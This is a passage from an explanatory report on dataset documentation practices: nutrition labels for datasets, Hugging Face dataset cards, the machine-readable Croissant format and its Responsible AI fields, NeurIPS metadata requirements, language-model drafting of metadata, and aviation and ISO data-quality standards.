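The label records that nobody documented the patients' skin tones, that harmless lesions vastly outnumber cancers, and that the dataset leaves out rare diagnoses such as Merkel cell carcinoma. The cropped images have lower resolution than photographs from a modern phone. On that basis, the label recommends the dataset for training software that sorts cases by urgency, but advises against using it to diagnose rare lesions or to build models for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues note that earlier research found that leading skin-lesion models did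 significantly worse on darker skin.

In this label, green means safe, yellow means risky and grey means unknown, whereas yellow in the 2020 version meant a problem with a known remedy. The new scheme is closer to what most people would guess, and grey is an improvement because it separates risks that nobody could assess from those that somebody examined and dismissed.

A shared label format also makes datasets easier to compare. The 2020 ISIC dataset has more than 30,000 magnified images, which suit tools for dermatologists. SLICE-3D is larger, but it suits tools that handle photographs sent in by patients. A developer who saw only the number of images might pick SLICE-3D for both kinds of tool.

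### How many labels exist

The project's own labels that its papers and partners name are few:

| Dataset | Contents | Partner or source |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars for Docs | Payments to doctors | ProPublica |
| COVID Tracking Project | US pandemic data by state | *The Atlantic* |
| New York housing data | Evictions and housing complaints | JustFix.nyc |
| ISIC 2018 | Skin lesions | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
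| ISIC 2020 | Skin lesions | Memorial Sloan Kettering |
| LAION-5B | Images with captions from the web | None named |
| SLICE-3D | Skin lesions | Memorial Sloan Kettering and other hospitals |

Fabris and colleagues' labels for three fairness datasets bring the total to ten. There are probably more, since the project's home page gave no count in 2024. *Dataset Nutrition Label*, an undated case study from the Harvard Kennedy School, mentions plans for 10 to 20 labels on datasets often used as benchmarks, but it is unclear how many the project finished. Even 30 labels would cover only a tiny share of the public datasets on Hugging Face.

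A label can also be hard to find from the dataset's own page. The project lists a collaboration on ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language. Microsoft's main page for the data, *ASL Citizen*, describes the signers' consent and offers the download but doesn't mention a label.

The project's latest known work is the SLICE-3D paper, which Li and colleagues, including two project members, published in late 2025. There is no clear evidence of new labels in 2026. The project's influence probably extends beyond its own output. It lists Apple's privacy labels and Google's model cards among the related work that this area of research inspired.

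There appears to be no controlled test of whether the label changes which dataset people choose. Li and colleagues write that its effect on dataset selection and model performance "remains underexplored". Consumer Reports listed user research among the project's plans for 2023, and Boyd's small trial tested a datasheet, not a label. Researchers could run a suitable experiment fairly cheaply by asking developers to choose between ISIC 2020 and SLICE-3D for a described product, giving the labels to a random half, and counting how many in each half picked the unsuitable dataset. For now, the case for the label rests on evidence from food and privacy labels and on users' opinions.

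### Objections and the project's replies

The ground-truth module treats its outside data as correct, so a poor reference dataset can mislead users. In the prototype, the census data was three to five years older than the payments data. Holland and colleagues accept that bad reference data could make comparisons useless or harmful, and propose labelling the reference datasets too, with a section for comments. Such a label would help a user spot an old census, but it couldn't fully verify the census, because its own ground-truth module would need another trusted dataset. The problem has mattered less since 2020, when the module was removed along with most of the other statistics.

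Outsiders can't label closed data, because writing a label requires the data or at least good information about it. In 2018 the project proposed that a company could publish a label in place of its data, so that auditors could learn what they needed without seeing the contents. But the modules that would tell an auditor most about hidden biases, such as the ground-truth correlations, also reveal the most data, by Holland and colleagues' own ratings. The modules that reveal little consist of text that the company writes about itself.

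The project now also offers to build "certified" labels for companies' proprietary datasets. A label built by an outsider is better than a company's description of its own data, but the public still can't check it. If the company pays for the work, the project also has a reason to be lenient.

Labels can become outdated. Chmielinski and colleagues date each label and argue that much of its content stays valid as long as the dataset's columns and uses stay the same. That is reasonable for a dataset that only gains rows, but a column can keep its name while its meaning changes. For example, if a state began to include probable cases in its daily COVID total, the column would look the same, but the label's alert about undercounting would be wrong.

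Chmielinski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that future versions of the label might allow somebody to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems. They said this was not yet possible, presumably because their own team made every label. Label Maker lets other people write the answers, so preventing this now depends on the project's review. SLICE-3D went through that review, but the project's website described its label validation process as unfinished. The project also says that alerts don't divide datasets into good and bad, since no dataset is perfect.

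Honest authors can also disagree. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the process is partly subjective and may vary between labels, and that many dataset makers lack the resources for manual work and expert review. The newsletter *Data Tools* calls the labels "only a starting point" for this reason. If two authors disagree on whether a risk deserves yellow or green, differences between their labels may reflect their judgment more than the data.

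### How far the food analogy holds

Nutrition labels on food work partly because they appear on almost every packet, so shoppers are suspicious when one is missing. Chmielinski's team had noticed this reaction in themselves. Few datasets have labels, so a missing one raises no suspicion. A voluntary scheme also attracts careful publishers, while those with the worst data have the least reason to take part. Only a law, or a platform that refuses unlabelled data, would make them label it.

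The Daily Value is harder to copy than the legal duty because it relies on most adults needing roughly similar amounts of salt or fat, and datasets have no average user. A dataset with a fifth of its images taken at night might suit a railway but have far too many night images for a camera in a factory that works only by day. The use cases of 2020 were a sensible response because they replace a general benchmark with the user's purpose. The allergen warning is therefore a better comparison than the nutrition panel, since it needs no recommended amount, only an accurate statement of what is present and a reader who knows what to avoid.

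Benchmarks could still work within one field. For example, dermatologists might agree on a minimum number of training images for each skin tone. SLICE-3D couldn't be checked against that minimum because it doesn't record skin tone, so datasets would first need to record it.

In 2023, the Data Nutrition Project studied quality measures for the Humanitarian Data Exchange, the United Nations platform for sharing data on crises. Its account for the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs the platform, describes a score tried on two datasets. The score measured how much information was available about a dataset, not how good that information was. This makes it possible to compare datasets as different as a refugee count and a rainfall table, but a dataset with poor sampling would score well if the sampling were fully described.

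The team also warned that scores could discourage organisations from being open about weaknesses, or from sharing data at all. Unlike a food company, which can't keep its ingredients secret, a dataset's owner can respond to an unflattering label by withdrawing the data. The team advised that the platform should define and display the information it wants, while the organisations that know the data supply it. It added that compulsory metadata fields would make some of this information easier to collect.

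## Dataset cards, machine-readable metadata and how completely they are filled in

Hugging Face shares the work of documentation with uploaders, much as the Data Nutrition Project recommended for the United Nations' data platform. Uploaders write the dataset card, the README page that introduces a dataset, and Hugging Face offers a template for it. For datasets in supported formats, Hugging Face also generates a Croissant file, which describes the data in machine-readable form.

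### The dataset card

The template that Hugging Face recommended in March 2023 had five sections and 17 subsections, which Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) list in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*.

| Section | Subsections |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary, supported tasks, languages |
| Dataset structure | A typical instance, the data fields, the splits |
| Dataset creation | Reasons for making it, source data, annotations, personal and sensitive information |
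| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases, other known limitations |
| Additional information | Curators, licence, citation, contributors |

The template covers much of what a datasheet does, in less detail, but it has no subsection on maintenance. It also lacked a section on how to use the data. About a third of card authors added one, and Yang and colleagues recommend adding it to the template.

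### How many people had filled it in by 2023

Yang and colleagues examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets with any text on their card made up 30.9% of the total and received 95.0% of all downloads.

A program then searched each non-empty card for the exact titles of the five sections and checked whether any text followed them. All five sections had text in 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded cards, but in only 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. A card with a few words under each heading passes this test, while a thorough card that uses its own headings fails.

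Among the top 100 cards, the description took up 36.2% of the text and the structure 33.6%. "Considerations for using the data", the section on biases and limitations, took up 2.1%. That figure measures length, and at least 86 of the 100 cards had some text in the section. Later work sometimes misquotes it. Arda and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that people complete the responsible-AI sections less than 2% of the time.

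A short section can still be useful. A card for FRSign could say "No rain, snow or fog" in five words, and that would be among the most useful facts a railway could learn from it. But Yang and colleagues found that the section took up little space in cards for datasets at every level of popularity, so the low figure probably reflects how little attention card authors gave it.

### Does a good card make a dataset popular?

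Yang and colleagues call the link between documentation and downloads a potential correlation, and their data can't support a much stronger claim. Because 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, the 95.0% figure depends mostly on whether a few dozen famous datasets had cards. It gives almost no indication of how a card would affect downloads of an ordinary dataset.

A clear card may make a dataset more popular by helping people find and trust it, but popularity may also lead to better cards, because users ask for documentation or write it themselves. Something else may also explain both, such as a well-known research paper that made the dataset famous and provided material for its card. The template's "contributors" entry includes a thank-you to the GitHub user who added the dataset, which suggests that volunteers wrote some cards for datasets that were already well known.

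Better evidence would come from datasets that started without a card. Researchers could compare downloads of these datasets before and after someone added one, alongside downloads of similar datasets that never got one.

More recent data suggest a fairly weak link between completeness and downloads. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected 6,481 dataset cards on 20 August 2025, all for datasets with a linked research paper. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sort the text of each card into 12 fields and rate its own confidence in each, then combined the ratings into a completeness score. The rank correlation between this score and downloads was 0.257, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The link across the whole site could be stronger, because the score partly measures the model's confidence and limiting the sample to datasets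 with papers excludes most of the badly documented ones.

As in 2023, privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations were among the least complete fields. Cards for datasets labelled by crowdworkers were markedly less complete than others, with a correlation of −0.384. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because crowdsourced projects are hard to coordinate. The gap is unfortunate, because information about how annotators worked and how often they agreed matters most when there were many of them.

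These cards are a selected group, so they can't be used to update the 30.9% figure. Hugging Face now has more than 30 times as many datasets as in March 2023, so that percentage is best treated as a historical figure.

### How Croissant describes a dataset

A person can read a dataset card in a minute, but a program can't reliably tell from it which column holds the labels. Croissant solves this problem. It extends schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines, and stores the description as a JSON file, a plain-text format of names paired with values. Akhtar and colleagues divide the format into four layers:

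- **Dataset metadata** covers the name, description, version, licence and similar facts.
- **Resources** are the files, listed singly or as sets such as "every PNG image in this archive".
- **Structure** turns the files into records with named fields, whatever format the data came in.
- **Semantics** gives the fields a meaning for machine learning, such as which one is the label, which records belong to the test set, or which four numbers form a bounding box.

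Here is a shortened record for an invented set of railway images. It leaves out the entries that hold web addresses.

```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "Railway signals",
  "license": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "distribution": [
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "archive",
      "contentUrl": "signals.zip",
      "encodingFormat": "application/zip" },
    { "@type": "cr:FileSet", "@id": "image-files",
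      "containedIn": { "@id": "archive" },
      "includes": "*.png",
      "encodingFormat": "image/png" },
    { "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "labels",
      "contentUrl": "labels.csv",
      "encodingFormat": "text/csv" }
  ],
  "recordSet": [
    { "@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "signals",
      "field": [
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "signals/image",
          "dataType": "sc:ImageObject",
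          "source": { "fileSet": { "@id": "image-files" },
                      "extract": { "fileProperty": "content" } } },
        { "@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "signals/state",
          "dataType": "sc:Text",
          "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "labels" },
                      "extract": { "column": "state" } } }
      ] }
  ],
  "rai:dataLimitations": "No rain, snow or fog."
}
```

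The prefix "sc" marks terms from schema.org, and "cr" marks Croissant's own. The "distribution" part lists an archive, the images inside it and a table of labels. The "recordSet" part defines a record as an image plus the signal's state, and specifies where software can find each.

A full record also needs a rule for matching each image to its row in the table. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of PASS, a large collection of photographs. The rule removes ".jpg" from each file name and looks up the remaining string in a column of a separate table, which also holds the latitude and longitude. A program can then load every photograph with its location without special code for PASS.

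Akhtar and colleagues asked nine people to describe ten well-known datasets in Croissant, with three people for each dataset. The participants judged the format readable, understandable, complete and concise. But all nine came from the community that was developing Croissant, so the study gives little evidence of how newcomers would judge it.

### The Responsible AI fields

The last line of the example belongs to Croissant's Responsible AI (RAI) extension, described in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). The extension's designers compared existing formats, including datasheets and Data Cards, looked for overlaps and gaps, and tested the resulting fields on example datasets. Arda and colleagues count 20 RAI fields, from the labelling method to the maintenance plan.

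NeurIPS asks for a smaller set of eight entries. Six come from the RAI extension, and two use a web standard for recording provenance. The right-hand column shows what a railway might write.

| Entry | What it covers | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid | No rain, snow or fog |
| Biases | Groups or situations that appear too often or too seldom | One camera filmed most of the white signals |
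| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health, location or beliefs | Times and positions that could identify drivers |
| Use cases | What the data are meant to measure, with evidence that they do | Naming a signal's state, not finding obstacles |
| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and any safeguards | A misread signal could cause a collision |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any | No |
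| Source datasets | The datasets that this one derives from | None |
| Provenance activities | Collection, cleaning and labelling, and who or what did each | Two filming runs a month, labels assigned by hand |

Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in February 2026, extends this to permissions. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, it can express provenance and conditions of use through existing web standards, partly so that AI agents can evaluate datasets while searching. The Open Data Institute expects agents to check automatically whether they may legally and ethically use a dataset for a given task. However, agents can only read the terms that someone has entered. The licence audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found that Hugging Face often showed more permissive terms than the datasets' creators had chosen. If machine-readable metadata repeated these errors, agents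 could act on them faster.

### What software can read from the files

Software can get much of the information for a Croissant record from the dataset's files by listing them, computing their hashes, reading the column names and counting the rows. It has to guess each column's data type, and it can guess wrong. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and inspected the Croissant files that the platforms produced. The platforms sometimes labelled times of day as plain dates, or ID numbers as text. They left the structure description empty for heart recordings and for satellite images with 12 colour bands.

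These errors happen because some formats need specialist knowledge. A heart recording may consist of three files, one of which holds the sampling rate for the signal in another, so a program that treats each file separately can't interpret them. Al Attrach and colleagues wrote a tool with a separate reader for each such format. It runs on the data owner's computer, so it can be used on hospital records that may not be uploaded. On a laptop, it described 9.92 GB of data from MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, in 13 seconds. Writing a metadata record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset.

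They also tested it on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, and it produced a valid file for 24. Its data types matched those in the authors' submitted files for 97.9% of 235 fields, counting different numeric types as a match. This comparison is imperfect because many authors probably downloaded their files from the platforms that make the errors just described.

A good structural record describes a dataset and can also be used to check it. Al Attrach and colleagues removed a file from one dataset, renamed part of a recording and changed a column's name, and the standard Croissant software detected each change before any analysis began. A railway could use the same method to check every delivery of images from a supplier.

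A program cannot determine from the files why somebody made the dataset or which uses would be unwise. NeurIPS warns its authors that the platforms fill in only the core fields, so a person has to add the RAI entries. The tool by Al Attrach and colleagues divides the work in the same way, working out the structure itself while the user supplies the licence, the citation and the RAI entries.

### How far Croissant has spread

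Akhtar and colleagues counted over 400,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium that runs the Croissant project, reported a total of 700,000 by February 2026. The Open Data Institute puts the number on Hugging Face alone at more than 800,000. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main programming frameworks for machine learning, can load Croissant files, and Google's dataset search engine has a filter for datasets that have them. Dataverse, which many universities use to publish research data, also supports the format. CKAN, the software behind many governments' open-data sites, supports it through an optional extension that puts the description in each dataset's web page (CKAN, *Croissant ML*).

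These totals mainly reflect decisions by a few platforms. When Hugging Face began generating Croissant files automatically, hundreds of thousands of datasets gained one without their makers doing anything. A dataset with an empty card can still have a valid Croissant file. The format's spread has made data easier to load and find, but the totals don't measure how many datasets document their limitations.

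### From encouragement to requirement at NeurIPS

Authors have a stronger reason to write that account when a conference requires it for publication. NeurIPS opened a track for dataset papers in 2021. According to Winata and colleagues, the track required a public link and a licence from the start but only encouraged datasheets, nutrition labels and data statements. In 2022 it tightened the licence rule and introduced a policy on structured metadata, and in 2023 it began asking authors to disclose their use of language models.

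In 2024 the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track encouraged authors to submit a Croissant file. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the tools were immature and many authors found the work burdensome. A year later, when four hosting platforms were generating the files automatically, the organisers made them compulsory. NeurIPS warned that it might reject a paper without review if the file was invalid or the data inaccessible. For file types that Croissant can't handle, NeurIPS accepts a description of the dataset and a list of its files, according to its *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ*.

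The requirement doesn't seem to have driven people away. According to NeurIPS, submissions rose from 1,820 in 2024 to 1,995 in 2025, although they had been doubling every year until then. Reviewers received automatic checklists and summaries based on the files. Arda and colleagues cite post-acceptance surveys in which 16% of authors reported difficulties submitting, mostly with hosting limits or creating the Croissant file. These surveys would have missed anyone who gave up before submitting.

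For 2026 the organisers added the eight entries on responsible use. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset submission without them. Under the hosting guidelines, missing answers may be grounds for rejection. Authors can write the entries in an online editor and check the file with a validator.

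The rule reasonably allows authors to point to the relevant part of the paper when something, such as an equation, doesn't fit the format. A validator may well accept "see Appendix C", but a program comparing the biases of a hundred datasets could not use it. Reviewers check that the answers are present, but nobody has time to check that they are true. Comparing RAI entries from 2025, when they were optional, with those from 2026 would show whether the requirement produced fuller answers or mostly pointers and stock phrases.

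Other conferences asked for much less when Winata and colleagues compared them in mid-2025:

| Conference | Rule for dataset papers |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Croissant file required |
| LREC (language resources) | Information about the dataset required, in no standard format |
| Interspeech (speech) | Checklist since 2024, covering languages, hours of audio and the distribution of labels |
| ACL, EMNLP and related language conferences | Forms and datasheets encouraged |
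| ICML and ICLR (machine learning) | No checklist or datasheet |
| CVPR, ICCV and ECCV (computer vision) | Neither required nor promoted |

An author who doesn't want to document a dataset can submit the paper to another venue. Interspeech's checklist deserves more attention than it gets, because authors who fill it in give figures that readers can compare and reviewers could recount.

### What dataset papers document

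If the missing information were written down, most of it would be in papers. For CroissantMiner, Arda and colleagues searched 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly datasets that people often download from Hugging Face, for the information needed to fill 30 Croissant fields (10 core fields and 20 RAI fields). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, drafted the answers for every paper. For 102 of the papers, at least three people then rated each answer against the text and corrected it where necessary, but nobody checked the answers for the other 500.

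On average, a paper documented 19.2 of the 30 fields, or 64.0%. Papers on question-answering datasets documented the most, with an average of 21.0, and those on robotics the fewest, with 17.7. Some fields were documented far more often than others.

| Field | 102 papers checked by people | 500 unchecked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 100% | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Biases | 74% | 49% |
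| Analysis of label quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per instance | 57% | 41% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotators' backgrounds | 43% | 30% |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Licence | 24% | 19% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |
| Imputation (filling gaps with estimates) | 4% | 2% |

The checked papers look better documented overall, at 72.3% against 62.3%, but some of that gap comes from the method. People had to decide for every paper whether the dataset was still being updated, while the model answered only when the text mentioned updates, so this field was filled in for 100% of the checked papers and 8% of the others. It accounts for about three of the ten percentage points.

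A figure can be low for reasons other than neglect. Few makers of an image collection would estimate missing values, so most have nothing to report about imputation, and an empty field doesn't show whether they skipped the step or just didn't mention it. The licence figure is low partly because Arda and colleagues counted only what the paper states, and many authors give the licence on the download page. Missing information about the collection period and the annotators' backgrounds is harder to excuse. Every dataset has a collection period, and users need the dates to judge whether the data are out of date.

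These datasets are also popular and have published papers, so the average dataset on Hugging Face is almost certainly worse documented. A field counts as documented whether the paper gives it a page or a sentence, so the 95% for limitations is compatible with the tiny share of text that card authors gave to limitations in 2023.

Even a filled field can be ambiguous. Raters agreed on the publisher slightly less than expected by chance (AC1 = −0.09), because some named the website that hosts the data, others the conference, and others the authors' university. The Croissant specification needs to define "publisher" more precisely, because authors can't resolve the ambiguity by taking more care.

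### Letting a language model write the draft

Arda and colleagues then tested whether software could fill in the 30 fields from a paper. They compared 24 systems on 88 of the checked papers. Simple rules scored the core fields, and another language model graded the RAI fields as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one go, scored 0.709. Splitting the work among several specialised steps always made the results worse. On RAI fields that the paper documented, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 2.4% of the answers when it read the paper in one go, and between 10.9% and 14.8% in the four versions that split the work.

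The models are older than today's best, so a score of at least 0.709 is now possible. However, the grader was usually more lenient than the human when their verdicts differed. They matched in 71.5% of a sample of 200 answers, about as often as two people matched each other.

Scores were high for things a paper describes at length, such as the intended uses (0.98) or the collection method (0.94), but much lower for the licence (0.42) and for personal or sensitive information (0.53). Part of the problem is that models tend to write something even when the paper contains no answer. This is most harmful for fields such as biases and social impact, where a plausible guess reads like an admission by the dataset's makers.

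Arda and colleagues sensibly propose that the model draft the record and mark the fields where it is likely to be wrong, and that authors correct these before submitting. At about 13 cents a paper, cost is no obstacle. Authors could easily correct most of the errors in the drafts. Of the cases that raters flagged, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were answers in the wrong field, and only 9.7% were invented answers.

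One experiment by Arda and colleagues suggests that people who check a draft tend to accept it. They had ten papers rated again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Measured against the new answers, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Arda and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the benchmark and leave the drafting model out of the ranking. Some of the shift may be harmless, since a question about limitations can have several good answers, but ten papers are enough to show that the draft influences the final text. Gebru and colleagues wanted people to write their answers by hand for much the same reason. A conference could keep the benefits of both automated drafting and handwritten answers by letting software draft the factual fields and asking authors about biases and limitations before they see any suggestion.

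Other systems also fill gaps from outside the paper. Zhang and colleagues' AdaQE-CG searches the paper and the Hugging Face page repeatedly, rewording its questions until it finds nothing new. If a field is still empty, it looks for datasets with similar tags, picks the ten closest matches and writes an answer based on their cards. It never copies facts specific to one dataset, such as contact details, but it may borrow intended uses and limitations.

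Borrowing such a passage is risky because two sets of railway images may share every tag while only one lacks fog. Zhang and colleagues visibly mark each borrowed passage in their sample cards, and any system of this type should do the same. Language models acting as judges ranked the system's dataset cards above those written by human annotators, evidently because the models gave more credit than people did to fluent text in every field. Two groups of human judges rated the human-written cards higher on every criterion, with average scores of 3.59 and 3.70 out of 5, against 3.34 and 2.74 for the system's cards.

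The same researchers have since built a larger benchmark from 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that systems that fill in more fields tend to be less faithful to the source. They also had three models draft each card independently. The drafts were unusually similar on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little on the subject.

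Automatic drafting can therefore move facts from a paper into a standard file, even for old datasets whose makers have lost interest, but it can't restore facts that nobody recorded. In Arda and colleagues' test, models did worst on the papers that documented least, while the length of a paper made no difference. If a team never noted who labelled its images, the correct output is a blank, and the most useful next step is to ask the team while somebody there still remembers the answer.

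## Technical standards for dataset quality and documentation

A conference can reject a dataset paper that lacks the required metadata, but a company that builds a signal recogniser or a landing aid has to satisfy a certification authority, usually by following technical standards that the authority accepts. Picard and colleagues thought that standards bodies should ideally help write the DDS, which would have made it the kind of standard that authorities accept.

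No standards body, regulator or railway is known to have adopted the DDS, and its public version is still a draft. Later standards contain many similar requirements, but few of these can be shown to come from the DDS.

### What became of the DDS

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, published in March 2021 by the working group behind the DDS, lists data quality and representativeness among seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. Under that heading, the group asks how to prove that a dataset represents the ODD, how to quantify representativeness for images or text, and which of the training, validation and test sets need to be representative. The group evidently still considered the last question open, although the DDS had answered it two months earlier by requiring operational proportions for the performance test but not for training.

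Cappi and colleagues' 2024 paper on landing aircraft cites the DDS as a set of guidelines for building datasets, but takes its definitions of completeness, representativeness and accuracy from the draft of ED-324, an aviation standard. Two of the paper's eleven authors, both from SNCF, had contributed to the DDS, so even some DDS contributors had begun to work from another text.

The European aviation regulator EASA cites the working group's white paper in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, as an example of best practice on data quality and as a reference on sampling methods. The Concept Paper's reference list includes neither Picard and colleagues nor the DDS, but the data properties it requires look much like theirs, among them accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness and format. EASA says it started from the aeronautical data standard ED-76A. Picard and colleagues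 started there too, so the two lists would probably be similar even if nobody at EASA had read the DDS.

The evidence that the DDS influenced ED-324 itself is only circumstantial. Thales employed two of the DDS's contributors and also employs one of the two chairs of the ED-324 working group, so ideas from the DDS may have reached the group through Thales. The group's public page and its 2025 slides do not mention the DDS.

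Another French paper, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), from the industrial programme Confiance.ai, also turns an ODD into a list of attributes to sample, but this was already common practice in automated driving. The white paper lists the classification of railway signal images as one of the group's continuing use cases, but SNCF's later paper is about runways, and no railway standard is known to cite the DDS.

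### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper dates from 2024 and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It sets objectives for the applicant, the company that seeks approval, and suggests ways to meet them. The objectives on data follow much the same order as the DRS and DVP:

1. Define the parameters of the ODD, with their ranges and any dependencies between them.
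2. Write requirements for the data, covering their origin, labelling, format, accuracy, traceability, protection from corruption, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the three sets.
3. Have experts review the parameters and ranges.
4. Collect, label and prepare the data.
5. Divide them into training, validation and test sets.
6. Verify the data against the requirements throughout.

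The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats completeness and representativeness separately. To check completeness, an applicant can divide the operational design domain into cells, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and count the instances in each. To check representativeness, the applicant can use statistical tests, such as chi-squared, on simple parameters like altitude or time of day. EASA acknowledges that these parameters may not describe images in enough depth, because nobody can specify every possible background.

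For images, the Concept Paper describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended distribution. An applicant can test the discriminator by checking that it gives a high probability to suitable data and a low one to unsuitable data. The method needs no labels, but someone has to supply examples of suitable and unsuitable data. A discriminator developed without examples of dirty windscreens may not detect that a dataset lacks them.

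EASA calls a case a "novelty" if it fits every listed parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) but would fall outside the ODD if the applicant had listed a missing parameter. For example, if the ODD listed only weather and light, an image taken through a dirty windscreen would be a novelty. Adding the missing parameter helps, but only after someone notices the case.

The other data requirements are close to those of the DDS, with some differences in strictness:

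- **Traceability** has to run from each dataset back to the source data, and the applicant should show that every operation in between is reproducible, much as REC 8 of the DDS requires. For data from outside, however, the applicant may choose a later stage as the "origin" if it explains how the source was managed before that. This makes public datasets usable, at the cost of a weaker record of where they began.
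- **Independence** is stricter for critical systems. In a low-criticality application, EASA might accept some data common to the training and test sets, which REC 39 forbids outright.
- **Labels** need written annotation requirements and special attention during verification, but EASA names no measure of agreement between annotators.

EASA also wants quantified limits on how much worse a model could perform in service than in development. One classical formula it gives depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a family of models is. For a VC dimension of one million, the formula would require about 730 million training images to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and points instead to limits calculated from the test set, the approach in REC 44.

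The Concept Paper is guidance. EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. The affected rules include those on aerodromes, ground equipment and drone airspace, according to EASA's terms of reference for the work.

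In June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 3 of its AI guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more highly automated systems. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA still listed controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data as part of AI assurance.

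### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the missing detail. The main one is ED-324, which the engineering standards body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it.

Cappi and colleagues applied ED-324's draft definition of representativeness to their runway images. The DDS compares the data with the population found in operation, whereas ED-324 compares them with a specified distribution. A specified distribution makes the requirement possible to check, but any mistake in the specification carries over into the assessment. The definition also considers parameters one at a time, so a dataset can meet it while lacking combinations such as rain at night.

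SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the limits of the standard's first edition. The edition covers only supervised learning (training on labelled data) and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Companies cannot use it above assurance level C, the third of aviation's five levels. An aircraft system as critical as Picard and colleagues' signal recogniser would need level A, so the standard would not cover it. These limits are reasonable for a first edition, but they postpone coverage of the cases that prompted the work in France.

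The standard is also late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at the time the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a meeting on 7 December and a target date of 31 December. A companion report on use cases, meant to show engineers how to apply the standard, has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

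### ISO/IEC 5259

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a finished series that applies to any industry. ISO/IEC 5259 has five main parts, four from 2024 and one from 2025:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples |
| 2 | Data quality measures |
| 3 | Requirements and guidelines for managing data quality |
| 4 | A framework for the process, including labelling |
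| 5 | Governance, meaning who in an organisation answers for data quality |

ISO and IEC also planned a sixth part, a technical report on ways to visualise data quality.

Part 2 builds on two older standards for data in general, ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024, and adds characteristics that matter for machine learning, such as representativeness, balance and diversity. A typical measure is a ratio, X = A/B, where A is the number of items that have the desired property and B is the number checked. The table applies this ratio to a railway dataset with invented figures.

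| Property | Possible ratio | Result | What the ratio misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 14 of the 15 listed conditions appear | 0.93 | Proportions and combinations |
| Traceability | 9,700 of 10,000 images have a complete change log | 0.97 | Which models learned from each image |
| Label consistency | Two annotators agree on 94 of 100 images | 0.94 | Agreement by chance |

Ratios like these are easy to calculate and compare over time, but each needs careful interpretation. The first measures coverage, so a single fog image is enough for fog to count as present. Traceability in ISO/IEC 25012 means an audit trail of who accessed the data and what they changed, which corresponds to REC 19. The DDS also calls for links from the data to requirements and models. The last ratio is plain observed agreement, which can be high even when annotators seldom agree on a rare label such as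 violet.

The series defines quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements, so the organisation that uses the data chooses the target values. Two companies can therefore both conform with very different datasets.

### The European and American drafts

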